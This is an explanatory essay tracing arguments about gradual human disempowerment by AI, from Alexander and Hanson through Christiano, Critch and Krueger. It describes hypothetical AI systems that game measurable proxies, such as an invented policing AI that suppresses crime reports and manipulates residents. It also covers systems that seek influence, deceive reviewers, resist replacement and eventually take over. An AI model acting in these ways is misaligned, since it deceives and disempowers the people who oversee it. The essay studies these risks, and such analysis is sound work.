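This is the process that Kulveit and colleagues later described, with ordinary firms in place of uploads and profitable decisions in place of a revolt. Alexander also raised the obvious objection. Companies arise to serve human customers or to supply other companies that do, and people own them, directly or through other companies, so even a long chain of automated firms should end in human demand and human shareholders. He saw two ways this could fail. A few companies might accidentally form a closed loop, such as a steel producer that buys only mining robots and a robot maker that buys only steel. Or small distortions might add up. In a hypothetical chain where each company preserved 99% of the previous one's goals, only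 about 37% would be left after a hundred links. Alexander didn't know whether real economies allow much of either.

Alexander thought regulation would also be harder. Police could arrest the programmer of an automated taxi service that runs on digital currency, but the service could go on without him. Sufficiently intelligent companies would look for loopholes in every rule, so controlling them would become the same problem as giving a superintelligent machine the right goals, which is the problem in the standard story of AI risk. He didn't expect this gradual scenario to happen, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build a whole economy around AI.

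### Hanson's case for the emulation economy

Robin Hanson, who had analysed the economics of uploads since 1994, accepted much of this forecast but disputed the verdict. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world run by emulations ("ems"), in which copying keeps wages very low. Humans live far from the em cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments in the em economy. Hanson compares their marginal position to that of foragers and subsistence farmers today. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) found this a bizarre use of "marginalized". The later disagreement about relative disempowerment is similar, since Hanson's retired humans are comfortable but no longer matter very much.

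Hanson discussed what life would be like for ems in the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book. He pointed out that most people in history have been poor without living like slaves. Ems would work long hours, he said, but they need not feel pain, hunger or cold, and their virtual surroundings could be luxurious. Another participant objected that workers who ignored luxury would outcompete those who enjoyed it. Hanson agreed that the surroundings mustn't be too distracting but thought they could still be luxurious.

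Hanson also asked people to be slow to condemn their descendants. Foragers despised the customs of farmers, and farmers despised those of industrial society, yet few people today would want the foragers to have had their way. He compared the critics to parents thinking of disowning a child, who should first find out what the child enjoys and is proud of, and whether the disputed value is as central as they believe. An em world might contain far more beings who consider their lives worth living and be better at preventing extinction. But Hanson said he couldn't call it wrong to reject that world after looking at it closely.

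This is a good answer to disgust at an unfamiliar way of life, but a weaker one to Bostrom's first scenario, in which there may be no descendants to ask. Bostrom and Hanson disagree less about ethics than the tone of the debate suggests. Hanson's ems have recognisably human minds because they are copies of human minds. His picture is plausible if such minds remain the most productive workers, but if editing or newly designed AI produces better ones, competition removes the features that make an em's life worth defending. Current AI developers train new systems rather than scan brains, which makes Hanson's reassurance harder to apply.

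### Does competition really reward the worst traits?

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* attributes the pessimism of Alexander's essay to an apparent assumption that people are entirely selfish. According to the post, niceness could win if people were 95% selfish. But in the example above, a group that gave up only 5% of its gains would still shrink to 1% of total wealth, in about 1,900 periods instead of 480. A little generosity changes the outcome only if generous people get something in return, for instance by finding one another and cooperating.

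In a debate on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, one side argued that competition has gone on for a very long time and has come nowhere near destroying all value. The other side compared this to drawing a target around an arrow that has already landed. Past competition shaped human values, so they naturally suit the conditions that produced them. History shows that competitiveness and human welfare can rise together for long periods, but not whether they will continue to do so once humans are no longer among the most effective competitors.

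The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel returned to the evolutionary argument in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a response to Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia*. Selection requires only heritable traits that make some lineages reproduce faster than others. A single AI system that copied itself and passed on a stable design would be enough to start it. Even systems with no interest in reproducing would then have to compete with its descendants for energy and space. Schwitzgebel therefore thinks futures without such competition would be unstable.

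Schwitzgebel is more hopeful than Bostrom about the winners, because evolution often rewards cooperation and sexual selection might favour benevolence or artistic taste. Bostrom's point about copying counts against the hope about sexual selection, since a mind that copies itself does not need to attract a mate. The hope about cooperation is more convincing, because trade and alliances would be valuable to almost any competitor. Schwitzgebel even sees some good in the struggle, since a world of rivals would at least avoid the boredom of a utopia in which everything is easy.

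### Compete now, enjoy later

A stronger reply is that someone who values music can put off listening to it. Suppose a third group shares the tastes of the slower group in the example but reinvests all its gains for 480 periods. It grows as fast as the purely competitive group and ends up with about 99 times as much to spend on music as the slower group, which spent along the way. Until then, the patient group behaves exactly like one that wants growth for its own sake, so competition weeds out impatient groups but not this one.

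Bostrom considered a version of this reply in 2004. Nobody thinks governments must tax investment to stop people from investing everything and consuming nothing, so perhaps a free market would also strike the right balance between competing and living well. He gave three reasons for doubt. Property rights may fail, through theft or laws that favour the more powerful. People's values may change before they act on them. And if everyone wants worthwhile lives to survive but no individual can secure this, each person may leave the sacrifices to others.

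The first reason is much weaker against patient agents, because Bostrom expected less productive agents to lose such conflicts, and patient agents are just as productive as their rivals. The third applies to people who want worthwhile lives to exist in general, and much less to those who are saving for their own enjoyment. The second is harder to answer. Humans die, their heirs want other things, and after ten generations a family may have forgotten why it was saving. Digital minds might be better at keeping their goals. Bostrom suggested that an upload could give a trusted copy of itself the power to reverse any change the upload would originally have rejected.

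Even then, a group that starts spending while its rivals continue to invest immediately begins to lose its share, so patient groups need either a binding truce or a point at which further investment gains nothing. The reply therefore weakens the claim that competition must destroy everything of value, but it doesn't entirely remove the need for agreement that led Bostrom to the singleton. It also doesn't address the quality of life during the investment period, which could last for most of history.

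Patience helps ordinary people only if they own something to invest. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined that most humans in a crowded digital economy might live meagrely on savings or state support, unable to afford the medicines and pleasures around them. The post *Superintelligence 18* calls this possible but not especially likely. It says people would do quite well if they held some capital, kept most of it safe from theft and trickery, and didn't multiply too fast.

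Those conditions are hard for anyone who lives on wages to meet. Growth can make manufactured goods almost free, but land and sunlight near the Earth are limited. A farmer who owns her field can stay on it as the economy grows, provided the law still protects her. A tenant has to outbid owners of automated factories, who may have a more profitable use for the site. If his income rises more slowly than theirs, he can lose access to food and housing even while total output grows rapidly. Alexander hoped that governments or charities would give every citizen a few shares in the automated economy. The shares would help the tenant as long as the government continued to honour them when it no longer depended on his work or taxes.

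## Losing control through measurable goals, 2019

In *What failure looks like* (2019), a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, Paul Christiano imagined investors who keep their shares in an automated economy but can no longer use them to get what they want. Their companies grow more and more profitable, and they try to use the profits to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that they have succeeded.

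Christiano published the post on 17 March 2019. He began by rejecting the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. In Part I of his own story, people slowly lose control because AI is better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than the goals people actually have. In Part II, influence-seeking AI systems spread through society until a crisis ends human control. He called the two endings a whimper and a bang, words that Bostrom had used in 2002 for types of catastrophe.

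Near the top of the post, Christiano presented both parts as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", so his story is about AI that isn't intent-aligned. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on these sites, first took it for a general account of how AI could go wrong, partly because a formatting bug had garbled the copy he read. Christiano also wrote, "None of the concerns in this post are novel." He didn't say where they came from, and a reader called niplav complained that it was unclear whether he was summarising published texts or ideas common in his circle. The post is good evidence that people in the field already had these worries by 2019, but it doesn't show that the worries began there.

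### Why proxies come apart

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and send the ones that work. It is harder to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to tell which attempts succeeded. Christiano described machine learning as largely trying many things and doing more of what works. He therefore expected it to widen the existing gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and how well they can pursue goals that aren't.

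When a goal is hard to measure, people use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. Profit is a proxy for a company's value to its customers, and the number of reported crimes is a proxy for safety. Proxies often work well until someone optimizes hard for them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

Policing is one of Christiano's examples, and invented numbers can show how it could go wrong. A city has 10,000 crimes a year and victims report 60% of them, so the police record 6,000. The city hands policing to an AI system and rewards it for lowering that figure. The system could prevent 500 crimes with better patrols and street lighting, which would cost $5 million and lower the count by 300. It could also lengthen the complaint form so that only 57% of victims fill it in, which would lower the count by the same amount for $50,000. A system that tries both and compares only their cost and their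 effect on the count will choose the longer form.

| Year | Actual crimes | Share reported | Reported crimes | What happens (all figures invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 | People run the police. |
| 2 | 9,500 | 60% | 5,700 | The AI system sends patrols where they are most useful. |
| 3 | 10,000 | 48% | 4,800 | The system lengthens the form and cuts patrols to save money. |
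| 4 | 11,000 | 40% | 4,400 | The city shortens the form and also rewards the system when residents say they feel safe. The system floods them with reassuring news. |
| 5 | 12,500 | 32% | 4,000 | The system gives better protection to people who don't complain. |

Over the five years, reported crime falls by a third while actual crime rises by a quarter. In year 2 the proxy works as intended, which gives the city a reason to trust the system. The repair in year 4 fixes the fault officials noticed but adds a second target that the system can meet without making anyone safer.

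Christiano thought people would manage such repairs for a while. But as society grew more complex, the repairs would become too hard for human reasoning and would need AI trained by trial and error, again to pursue something measurable. In a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, he compared the AI to an employee who cares only about performance reviews. If the employee cheats in a weekly review, the employer can judge a month's work instead, and then three years' work. Each extension fixes every problem seen so far. Any remaining deception must be slower or more elaborate than any the employer has seen, so past experience gives little warning of it. In the worst case, the AI systems take over the reviewing and give themselves perfect marks forever.

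A country that saw the danger and slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong. They would be getting richer for a time, and the forces taking control from them would resemble familiar forces such as corporate lobbying. Eventually, human reasoning could no longer compete with manipulation that kept improving through trial and error, and human values would be one influence among many on the future.

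### Has this already happened?

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, gave the real example of CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and help decide promotions. It seems to have made cities much safer at first. Later, officers under-reported crimes and targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders. By one count, reported crime in New York fell 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. A proxy can therefore exaggerate success by a wide margin, though crime still fell a good deal if the officers were right. Clarke thought it plausible that the pressure to meet targets left cities less safe than they would otherwise have been, but the effect is hard to isolate because other reforms began at the same time.

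Some readers thought the problem described in Part I was not specific to AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether it described the future or the present, since institutions already struggle to pursue goals that short-term measures can't capture. Tobias Baumann, another commenter, argued that advanced AI might make this problem either better or worse, because a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this weakness. He was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with the methods of the time, and he added that overcoming the weakness would in some sense require solving alignment.

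The historical record so far mostly supports the sceptics. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, observed that since the industrial revolution people have relied on more proxies and optimised them harder, while life has kept improving. But people could see when a measure had failed and had the power to change it, whereas Christiano's prediction concerns a time when they could do neither.

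Donald Hobson, who suggested the trick with the complaint form, thought people would keep those advantages. A system that learns by trial and error has to get caught many times before it finds an abuse that nobody notices, and each scandal would make people slower to trust such systems. He expected the results to be no worse than modern capitalism. His argument is good for systems that can learn only from their own public failures, but weaker for a system that understands people well enough to predict what they will notice. Hobson set aside the possibility that someone would build a far more capable machine.

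Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was hopeful for another reason. If AI keeps improving, people can use it to improve their own reasoning, so human judgement need not stay as weak as it is today. This works only if at least some AI systems give sound advice even when nobody can score it quickly.

### A takeover spread over many systems

Part II begins with training, which developers use to search through a huge number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keep the ones that score well. One policy might aim only to do its task, while another might seek long-term influence and do the task well as a way to get it. Both would score the same, so the search could keep either.

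Christiano didn't know how often influence-seeking would appear in trained systems, but on balance he thought it very plausible that it would appear by default. He worried that many different goals give a system reasons to seek influence, while the goal its makers intend is much more specific. He also saw a reason for hope, because training changes a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right goal before it was clever enough to gain anything by pretending to have it.

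Dishonest behavior in AI systems would be hard to remove once it appeared. If people gave more responsibility to systems that seemed honest, a dishonest system's best strategy would be to seem honest too. Automated inspectors might help, but they would be trained in a similar way and might have the same fault.

At first the influence-seeking systems would behave well and make themselves useful. A few would fail openly, such as an automated company that took its customers' money and disappeared. If people dealt with these small failures efficiently, they might never face a medium-sized one that frightened them into action. Eventually society would depend on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. From then on, the influence-seeking systems might gain more from a breakdown than from good behaviour. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could start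 a chain of failures, in which each system that stopped working properly pushed others into conditions they had never met in training. Control could also be lost more quietly, with generals finding one day that their automated forces ignore an order.

Part II is therefore a form of AI takeover. In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo matched its steps to Bostrom's story of an AI that hides its aims until it can turn on its makers. The main difference is that in Part II many systems turn on their makers after spreading through the economy, and no single system needs a decisive lead.

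Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, questioned whether the systems would turn against humans. He argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another. He added that every world leader could in principle launch a coup on the same day, but nobody worries much about it. Wei Dai replied that something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without needing much coordination. Ngo remained doubtful. When he later reread the post, he found it too vague about what the systems would control and how far they would have to cooperate, and he lowered his confidence in the scenario.

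Jan Kulveit, who became the first author of "Gradual Disempowerment" six years later, also commented on the post. He was cautiously optimistic about both parts. He thought human values might be combinations of measurable goals and a complex picture of the world, in which case good proxies could represent them. He also thought seeking influence might take more computation than just doing the task, so pressure to save on computing might partly suppress it. His 2025 argument does not rely on hidden influence-seeking, but he clearly knew this earlier account of a gradual loss.

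### How long would the quiet part last?

Part I is harder to classify. It describes no seizure of power, and on a first reading the machines keep pursuing their measured targets while people become irrelevant. The news site Vox summarised it in much the same way. Carl Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, objected in the comments that Christiano's phrasing misled readers into thinking no robot army would ever appear. Shulman argued that AI would end up controlling all the military force that mattered, whatever the route.

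Christiano agreed about Part II and admitted that he had conveyed its ending badly. For Part I, he did not think robot armies were a short-term concern. He thought developers could probably train systems to avoid anything that looked terrible on video, and that the deeper problem would be facts too complicated for people to follow. But he also expected very capable AI to speed everything up, so the period he had described might be brief. He wrote that if somebody has built a vast structure around the sun by 2050, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048. He called Part I "misleading" in the sense that an outright robot takeover might follow about a year after things went wrong.

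Shulman doubted that the middle stage could last even that long. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage. If they had already lost the power to undo it, they would soon lose everything else.

This exchange weakens the resemblance to the 2025 argument. The original text reads as if it describes a slow decline that could continue until humanity had spread through the stars, and many later readers took it that way. But Christiano seems to have meant the final period before a takeover, which he described at length because it was the last chance to act.

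Wei Dai objected instead that one vivid story would crowd out the others. He listed several that he thought the post left out or underplayed, including propaganda so effective that it drives everyone insane, and AI-run companies that keep merging until one AI controls a whole country's economy. Christiano thought the mergers would make his own scenario worse, but he treated the propaganda as a separate problem from intent alignment. That separation puzzled Wei Dai, because propaganda optimised for its effect on people looked to him like an extreme case of Part I.

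### Hanson's objection from agency

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, based his objection to Christiano on the economic study of principals and agents. A principal, such as a landowner, hires an agent, such as a steward. The landowner can't see everything the steward knows and does, so the steward can earn more than the landowner would otherwise have to pay him. Economists call the excess an agency rent. The landowner may also get less of what he wants.

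Hanson thought such losses probably grow in rough proportion to the activity. If an estate produces twice as much, the landowner loses about twice as much to the steward but still gains overall. On Hanson's reading, the story required losses to AI agents to grow so much faster than output that people ended up ruined, and he knew of nothing in the literature to support this. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find that they extract only limited rents. He also asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and suspected that the child would do better with more capable ones.

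Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, replied with examples of real child monarchs who were overthrown. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argued that economists study settings in which courts and rivals punish gross betrayal, and that people can't count on such institutions to restrain powerful AI. A commenter objected that a list of deposed children proves little unless children lose their thrones more often than adults do. The objection is fair, but Armstrong's point about institutions doesn't depend on the list.

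*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) gives a more careful answer. Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his story required extreme rents, and he said it didn't. AI systems might earn ordinary rents, save them, and become a rich and powerful class. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People would be wealthier but have a smaller share of influence over the future, and a conflict could leave them poorer in absolute terms. Economists study how large a rent an agent can extract, but have little to say about an agent who later spends it on weapons.

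Carlier and Davidson also doubted that existing models could settle the matter. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Small changes in the assumptions also alter the results a great deal, and most models assume that a court will enforce the contract. Hanson replied that people make these complaints about economic theory in general. He said he had claimed only that those who expect AI to be a radical exception should have to argue for it, not that the literature disproved Christiano's story.

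Hanson's reading was reasonable at the time, as Carlier and Davidson acknowledged, because phrases such as "extortion and theft" suggest that people become worse off in absolute terms. The clarification answers his objection but makes the claim more modest. If there is no conflict, the catastrophe is a loss of relative influence, and calling that a catastrophe requires the same value premise as the case against relative disempowerment. Carlier and Davidson weren't sure why people should care about their share of influence instead of its total amount. Their best guess was that resources are finite, so one party's gain in influence is another's loss.

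### What would make the loss permanent

A bad proxy is an existential catastrophe only if people can't replace it later. Clarke noticed that Part I says little about why they couldn't, and proposed five reasons. Companies and governments that gave up AI would lose to those that kept it. People who profit from the systems would lobby against restrictions. Favorable statistics would make it unclear whether anything was wrong. Society would come to depend on AI as it does on electricity, and once machines did most medical and legal work, the schools that train doctors and lawyers would close. Finally, the AI systems might resist any change, because switching them off would lower their scores.

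His closest historical parallel was New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were its only inhabitants, and by 1872 the British had much of the control over its future. Early trade was mostly peaceful and made the Māori richer. A tribe that refused to trade risked going without muskets, and tribes without them suffered terribly in the wars that followed. So each tribe had a good reason to trade, but trade brought in more and more settlers. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring still more settlers. Later the British broke agreements, confiscated land and fought the Māori for control.

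The New Zealand parallel illustrates well how people can trade away their position through a series of sensible bargains. But the British had purposes of their own and used force when persuasion failed. The loss became permanent because of a rival with an army, which is closer to Part II than to a police computer that minimises complaints.

That raises the question of whether the AI systems in Part I are agents that plan towards their own goals, or just tools with badly chosen targets. Dependence alone doesn't seem enough to make the loss of control permanent. A city that can't do without automated police can still replace one system with a better one, unless the system prevents it. Clarke saw that this made a large difference. A narrow system that had to minimise complaints by the end of each day might bribe people to keep quiet, whereas a more general one could cut the funding of researchers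 working on a replacement.

Clarke later wrote a short summary of Christiano's post that begins with "many agentic AI systems". In a clarification that a reader copied into the comments, Christiano said he regarded the catastrophic versions of Part I as a form of misaligned power-seeking, which he considered the main way the problem would become permanent. On that view, Part I is also a takeover, though slow and undramatic. A reader who still prefers the version without agents has to rely on competition and dependence to explain why the loss would last. Andrew Critch's 2021 story about automated companies, "production web", put more weight on competition, and Christiano wrote a reply to it. A survey of researchers that year listed Part I separately from other takeover scenarios.

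Clarke was also unsure how bad the outcome would be. People might slowly die out, as some insects do in a world run by humans, or spend their lives in addictive virtual worlds. They might also live better than we do now but have little say over the rest of the universe. He thought Christiano had something like this last possibility in mind, but saw no strong reason to think it the most likely. In a footnote, he added that Part I might happen even if intent alignment succeeded, but left the idea for another time. That remark is closer to the 2025 position than anything in Christiano's post.

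### Enfeeblement by obedient machines

In *Human Compatible*, also published in 2019, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described a loss of control without any failure of alignment, though most of the book concerns machines with the wrong goals. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) noted that Russell starts from present-day problems, such as those at Facebook, and traces them to systems that optimise one easily described target. In an example very close to Part I, Russell argued that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can do better by making its users' opinions more extreme, because people with extreme views are easier to predict.

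Russell also described a different problem, enfeeblement, in which the machines do as people ask. If machines can do everything, people have less reason to learn how anything works, and each generation knows less than the one before. Russell pointed out that curiosity about science isn't part of human nature. Children who grew up alone in the woods might learn to survive, but they wouldn't write poetry or study physics, since it took thousands of years of culture to produce people who do. If the teaching stops, the interest may disappear along with the skill. He cited E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops" as an illustration. In it, a machine looks after everyone, nobody has useful work, and people pass the time listening to one another's lectures.

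Clarke's example of closed medical schools involves the same loss of skill, but there the loss matters because it leaves people dependent on AI systems that pursue the wrong targets. In Russell's case the targets are fine, and people could take back control at any time if they still knew how and still wanted to. Better alignment in Christiano's narrow sense wouldn't prevent this, because an assistant that does whatever its users ask will also do their thinking for them.

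Learning for pleasure may not preserve the ability to run a power grid or judge a law. Chess is more popular than ever, though computers have beaten the best human players for decades, but it is a hobby for a minority. Perhaps machines could sometimes decline to help, as a good teacher does, though they would then be overruling people for their own good. Russell looked mainly to culture for a remedy, and asked what upbringing would produce adults who stay curious, autonomous and vigorous when nothing requires them to be.

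## Failure among many AI systems and firms, 2020–2021

In *Human Compatible*, Russell simplified the problem of control by treating the human race as one person and its machines as one machine. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, asked what changes when many people and organisations each rely on many AI systems. Andrew Critch worked at Russell's research centre in Berkeley, and David Krueger, then in Montreal, later co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment". Their June 2020 report examines how each of 29 lines of technical research might make human extinction less likely or, if people used it carelessly, more likely.

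Critch and Krueger consider only extinction because readers can more or less agree on what it is and that it would be bad. They leave out Bostrom's categories of permanent stagnation and flawed realization. Their scope therefore excludes a future in which people live comfortably but no longer decide anything, which Kulveit and colleagues would count as a catastrophe. Critch and Krueger describe several ways people could lose influence, but they treat each as a step towards extinction.

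### AI that nobody can stop

Under their definition, an AI system or technology is *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation. The second condition is met only if people would fail even if all of them suddenly agreed to act. Steering the transformation in a better direction doesn't count as stopping it. Even if governments struggle to regulate the oil industry, it isn't prepotent, because people could close every well if they all wanted to.

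Prepotent AI need not be superintelligent. A virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by replicating faster than the immune system can respond, and AI that copied itself and used up resources fast enough could be unstoppable in the same way. It also need not be a single machine, because Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean any collection of automated decision-making units, whether they cooperate or compete. An entire economy could therefore be prepotent even if each company in it was easy to shut down.

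Critch and Krueger expect prepotent AI to kill people unless somebody takes great care to prevent it. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars. A powerful technology might change the Earth in many ways, most of which would be fatal to us. But an automated economy would grow out of one that people built for themselves, so its effects on the Earth wouldn't be random. Critch and Krueger concede that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into preventing it. Their argument is a good reason not to take survival for granted, but it doesn't show how likely survival is.

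The strict definition also excludes a case in which people could stop a harmful process at every stage but never do. This case matters for any gradual scenario. The two authors call it potentially very important but set it aside.

### From one operator to many

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI as delegation, and classify it by the number of people, then the number of AI systems. A company or state counts as one person if it is united enough. The examples in the table are invented.

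| Delegation | Example | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | A farmer uses one AI system to water her fields. | She has to get the system to do what she wants. |
| Single/multi | She adds separate systems for harvesting and selling. | Systems that each do their own job well may get in one another's way. |
| Multi/single | Forty farms share one system that divides up the river water. | The farmers disagree about what it should do. |
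| Multi/multi | Each farm has its own system, and all of them draw on the river. | Every system can serve its owner faithfully while the river runs dry. |

Most technical work on AI safety had dealt with a single AI system serving a single operator. Critch and Krueger agreed that this problem was still difficult, but they didn't expect that situation to last. They argued that once somebody builds a powerful AI system that does what its operator wants, outsiders will demand a share in controlling it, and its makers may disagree about how to use it. The makers can also earn money by selling copies, and rival laboratories will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger called this expectation the multiplicity thesis.

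Critch and Krueger were less sure whether people would cope. In 1987 governments agreed to ban the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists had discovered the damage. But generals in the First World War had machine guns and mustard gas before they had worked out tactics to match. In the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, competing firms' trading algorithms interacted in a way none of the firms had planned. Given this mixed record, Critch and Krueger made a recommendation instead of a forecast. They recommended that researchers work on the multi/multi problem before the world needs the answer.

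Other writers found a world of many AI systems reassuring. Eric Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could arrive as a growing range of services, each built for a bounded task, without any single agent pursuing its own goals. People could combine these services to do whatever a superintelligence could do, while still choosing the goals themselves and using differently built systems to check one another. Drexler's conclusion depends on people remaining the customers, whereas Critch and Krueger worried about what would happen once the customers were automated too.

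In their sketch of how that might happen, idealistic founders set up companies run entirely by AI, perhaps to make an industry more open or efficient. Such companies spread from finance and manufacturing to mining, drilling and forestry, until together they can supply everything they need. People then lose their "trade leverage", because the companies no longer depend on them as workers or customers. This applies D2, the premise that institutions serve people partly because they need them, to the economy. Since no single organisation would have built the machine economy, no one would be responsible for making it safe.

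### The production web

Critch developed the sketch into a full story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published on LessWrong on 31 March 2021. The story starts with software that analyses a company's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff for them. Companies that adopt it negotiate faster and close more deals, so the others have to adopt it or fall behind. Later versions write software, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, most of the human employees have left with generous retirement packages.

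The automated companies increasingly deal with one another. Construction, property, materials and power companies, and factories whose robots can build almost anything, can keep operating without outside input. Critch called this group the production web. Human-run banks are too slow for its members, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Courts can't help much either, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods.

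Even the companies' directors can't tell whether the machines are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and their facilities are well defended. The web of companies no longer depends on human approval, and it gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

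Critch credited Alexander with the earlier idea of an economy that runs without people. Alexander had thought a closed loop of companies might form by accident, but speed gives a better reason to expect one. A company that decides in seconds loses time whenever it deals with a company that waits for a manager's signature, so fast companies come to prefer one another. This explains why automated companies would trade among themselves, but not why they would stop trading with people, since a fast supplier can still earn money from slow customers as long as they can pay.

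### A pattern that survives a change of cast

Critch retold the story in three more versions with different actors, and people lose control in all four. In the second version, AI replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the third, some banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so the stricter countries relax their rules or decline. The fourth begins with a digital currency and software that negotiates deals by email, and passes the point of no return in its second year.

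He called such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. It is "robust" because it recovers from disturbances, and "agent-agnostic" because the result doesn't depend much on who carries out which step. For example, when a group walks to a restaurant, whoever is in front chooses the path, and if one person wanders off, the others carry on and she catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the idea and comments on the site as tkgilbert, explained it through markets. To understand such a failure, he would look at roles such as producer and consumer, and at monopolies, regulation and unions, before looking at what particular firms do.

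Competition to produce sustains the production web, so aligning or closing any one company changes little. Critch recommended both that developers give AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and that institutions reduce the competitive pressure to a tolerable level.

Critch's other main example is a war that starts by mistake. Two countries build systems that detect an attack and respond with all-out retaliation, and one of the systems malfunctions. Putting an officer between the detector and the weapons doesn't help if the officer has orders to retaliate whenever the detector reports an attack. Better detectors would lower the risk, but an error is fatal only because each side deters the other by threatening to retaliate. Critch connected this to structural risk, the idea that AI can cause harm through the situation it creates.

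Critch wrote all four stories to end the same way, so they can't establish that the pattern is robust. A reviewer of the post objected that nearly all its scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Companies with a strong market position can stay inefficient for years, and customers may turn against automation. Critch also noted research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards. His claim is most plausible for industries in which many evenly matched rivals copy one another quickly, and less plausible for an industry that two or three protected firms control.

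### How quickly could a closed sector grow?

Suppose an automated sector, made up of companies that trade mainly with each other, produces 1% of a country's output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. The ratio of the automated sector's output to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03 ≈ 1.262 every year. The sector produces half of all output when 1.262ⁿ = 99, which gives *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.262 ≈ 19.7 years. Its share is 9% after ten years, 52% after twenty and 92% after thirty. A government that waited until the sector reached a tenth of the economy would have about nine years left before it reached half.

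In those twenty years, the rest of the economy has also grown by 81%. On these figures, people's disempowerment is only relative, because the calculation leaves out scarce resources that the automated sector could outbid them for. It also leaves out taxes and ownership. If people hold the shares and receive the profits, the sector's growth makes them richer. The calculation also assumes steady 30% growth, which is generous because it would make the sector about 2,600 times as large over thirty years.

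### Would aligned AI warn its owners?

In a long exchange under the post, Christiano was most puzzled about why the shareholders would do so badly if the AI systems were aligned with them. He argued that an aligned company would automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as any rival, then pay out its profits or invest them as the shareholders wished. If its AI chief executive saw disaster coming, it could explain the danger to the board. AI systems acting for different owners could help arrange agreements and treaties, and if food or oxygen grew scarce, they would work as hard to secure it as they did to build factories. Greenblatt made much the same objection to "Gradual Disempowerment" four years later.

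Critch answered that the board would already have told the AI to stop asking. At first the board and the AI would meet regularly to check that the company was still doing what the directors wanted. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors hold fewer of them, even if the AI warns them that its decisions will suit them less well. The AI follows its instructions throughout. Every board wishes the other boards would stop cutting meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may stand in their way.

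Christiano saw a central example of misalignment in an AI that keeps the board content from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants. The dispute is partly about words. Critch thought of alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding up, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation applies only if the errors compound and nobody corrects them. Another reader suggested that the real disagreement was about how much work it takes to check an automated company. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the board skips the check because of competition, and better institutions could restore it. If a check takes a large part of the work that went into training the system, the main problem is technical.

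They also disagreed about how much companies gain by ignoring human needs. Christiano thought the gain was tiny. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income, when the average is 99%, would lose about half of their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his case.

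Critch accepted that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he feared that those who ignored them would gain an early lead. He argued that the parts of different societies that cared only about production might cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves did, because they would share one simple goal. Christiano asked for an example and objected that an American manufacturer that freely gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose money and be weeded out by competition. Critch replied that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained, but he didn't show why companies indifferent to people would find such deals more easily than anyone else. His scenario requires companies to compete hard enough to abandon their owners' interests and also cooperate well enough to defeat those owners, and the exchange didn't explain how they could do both.

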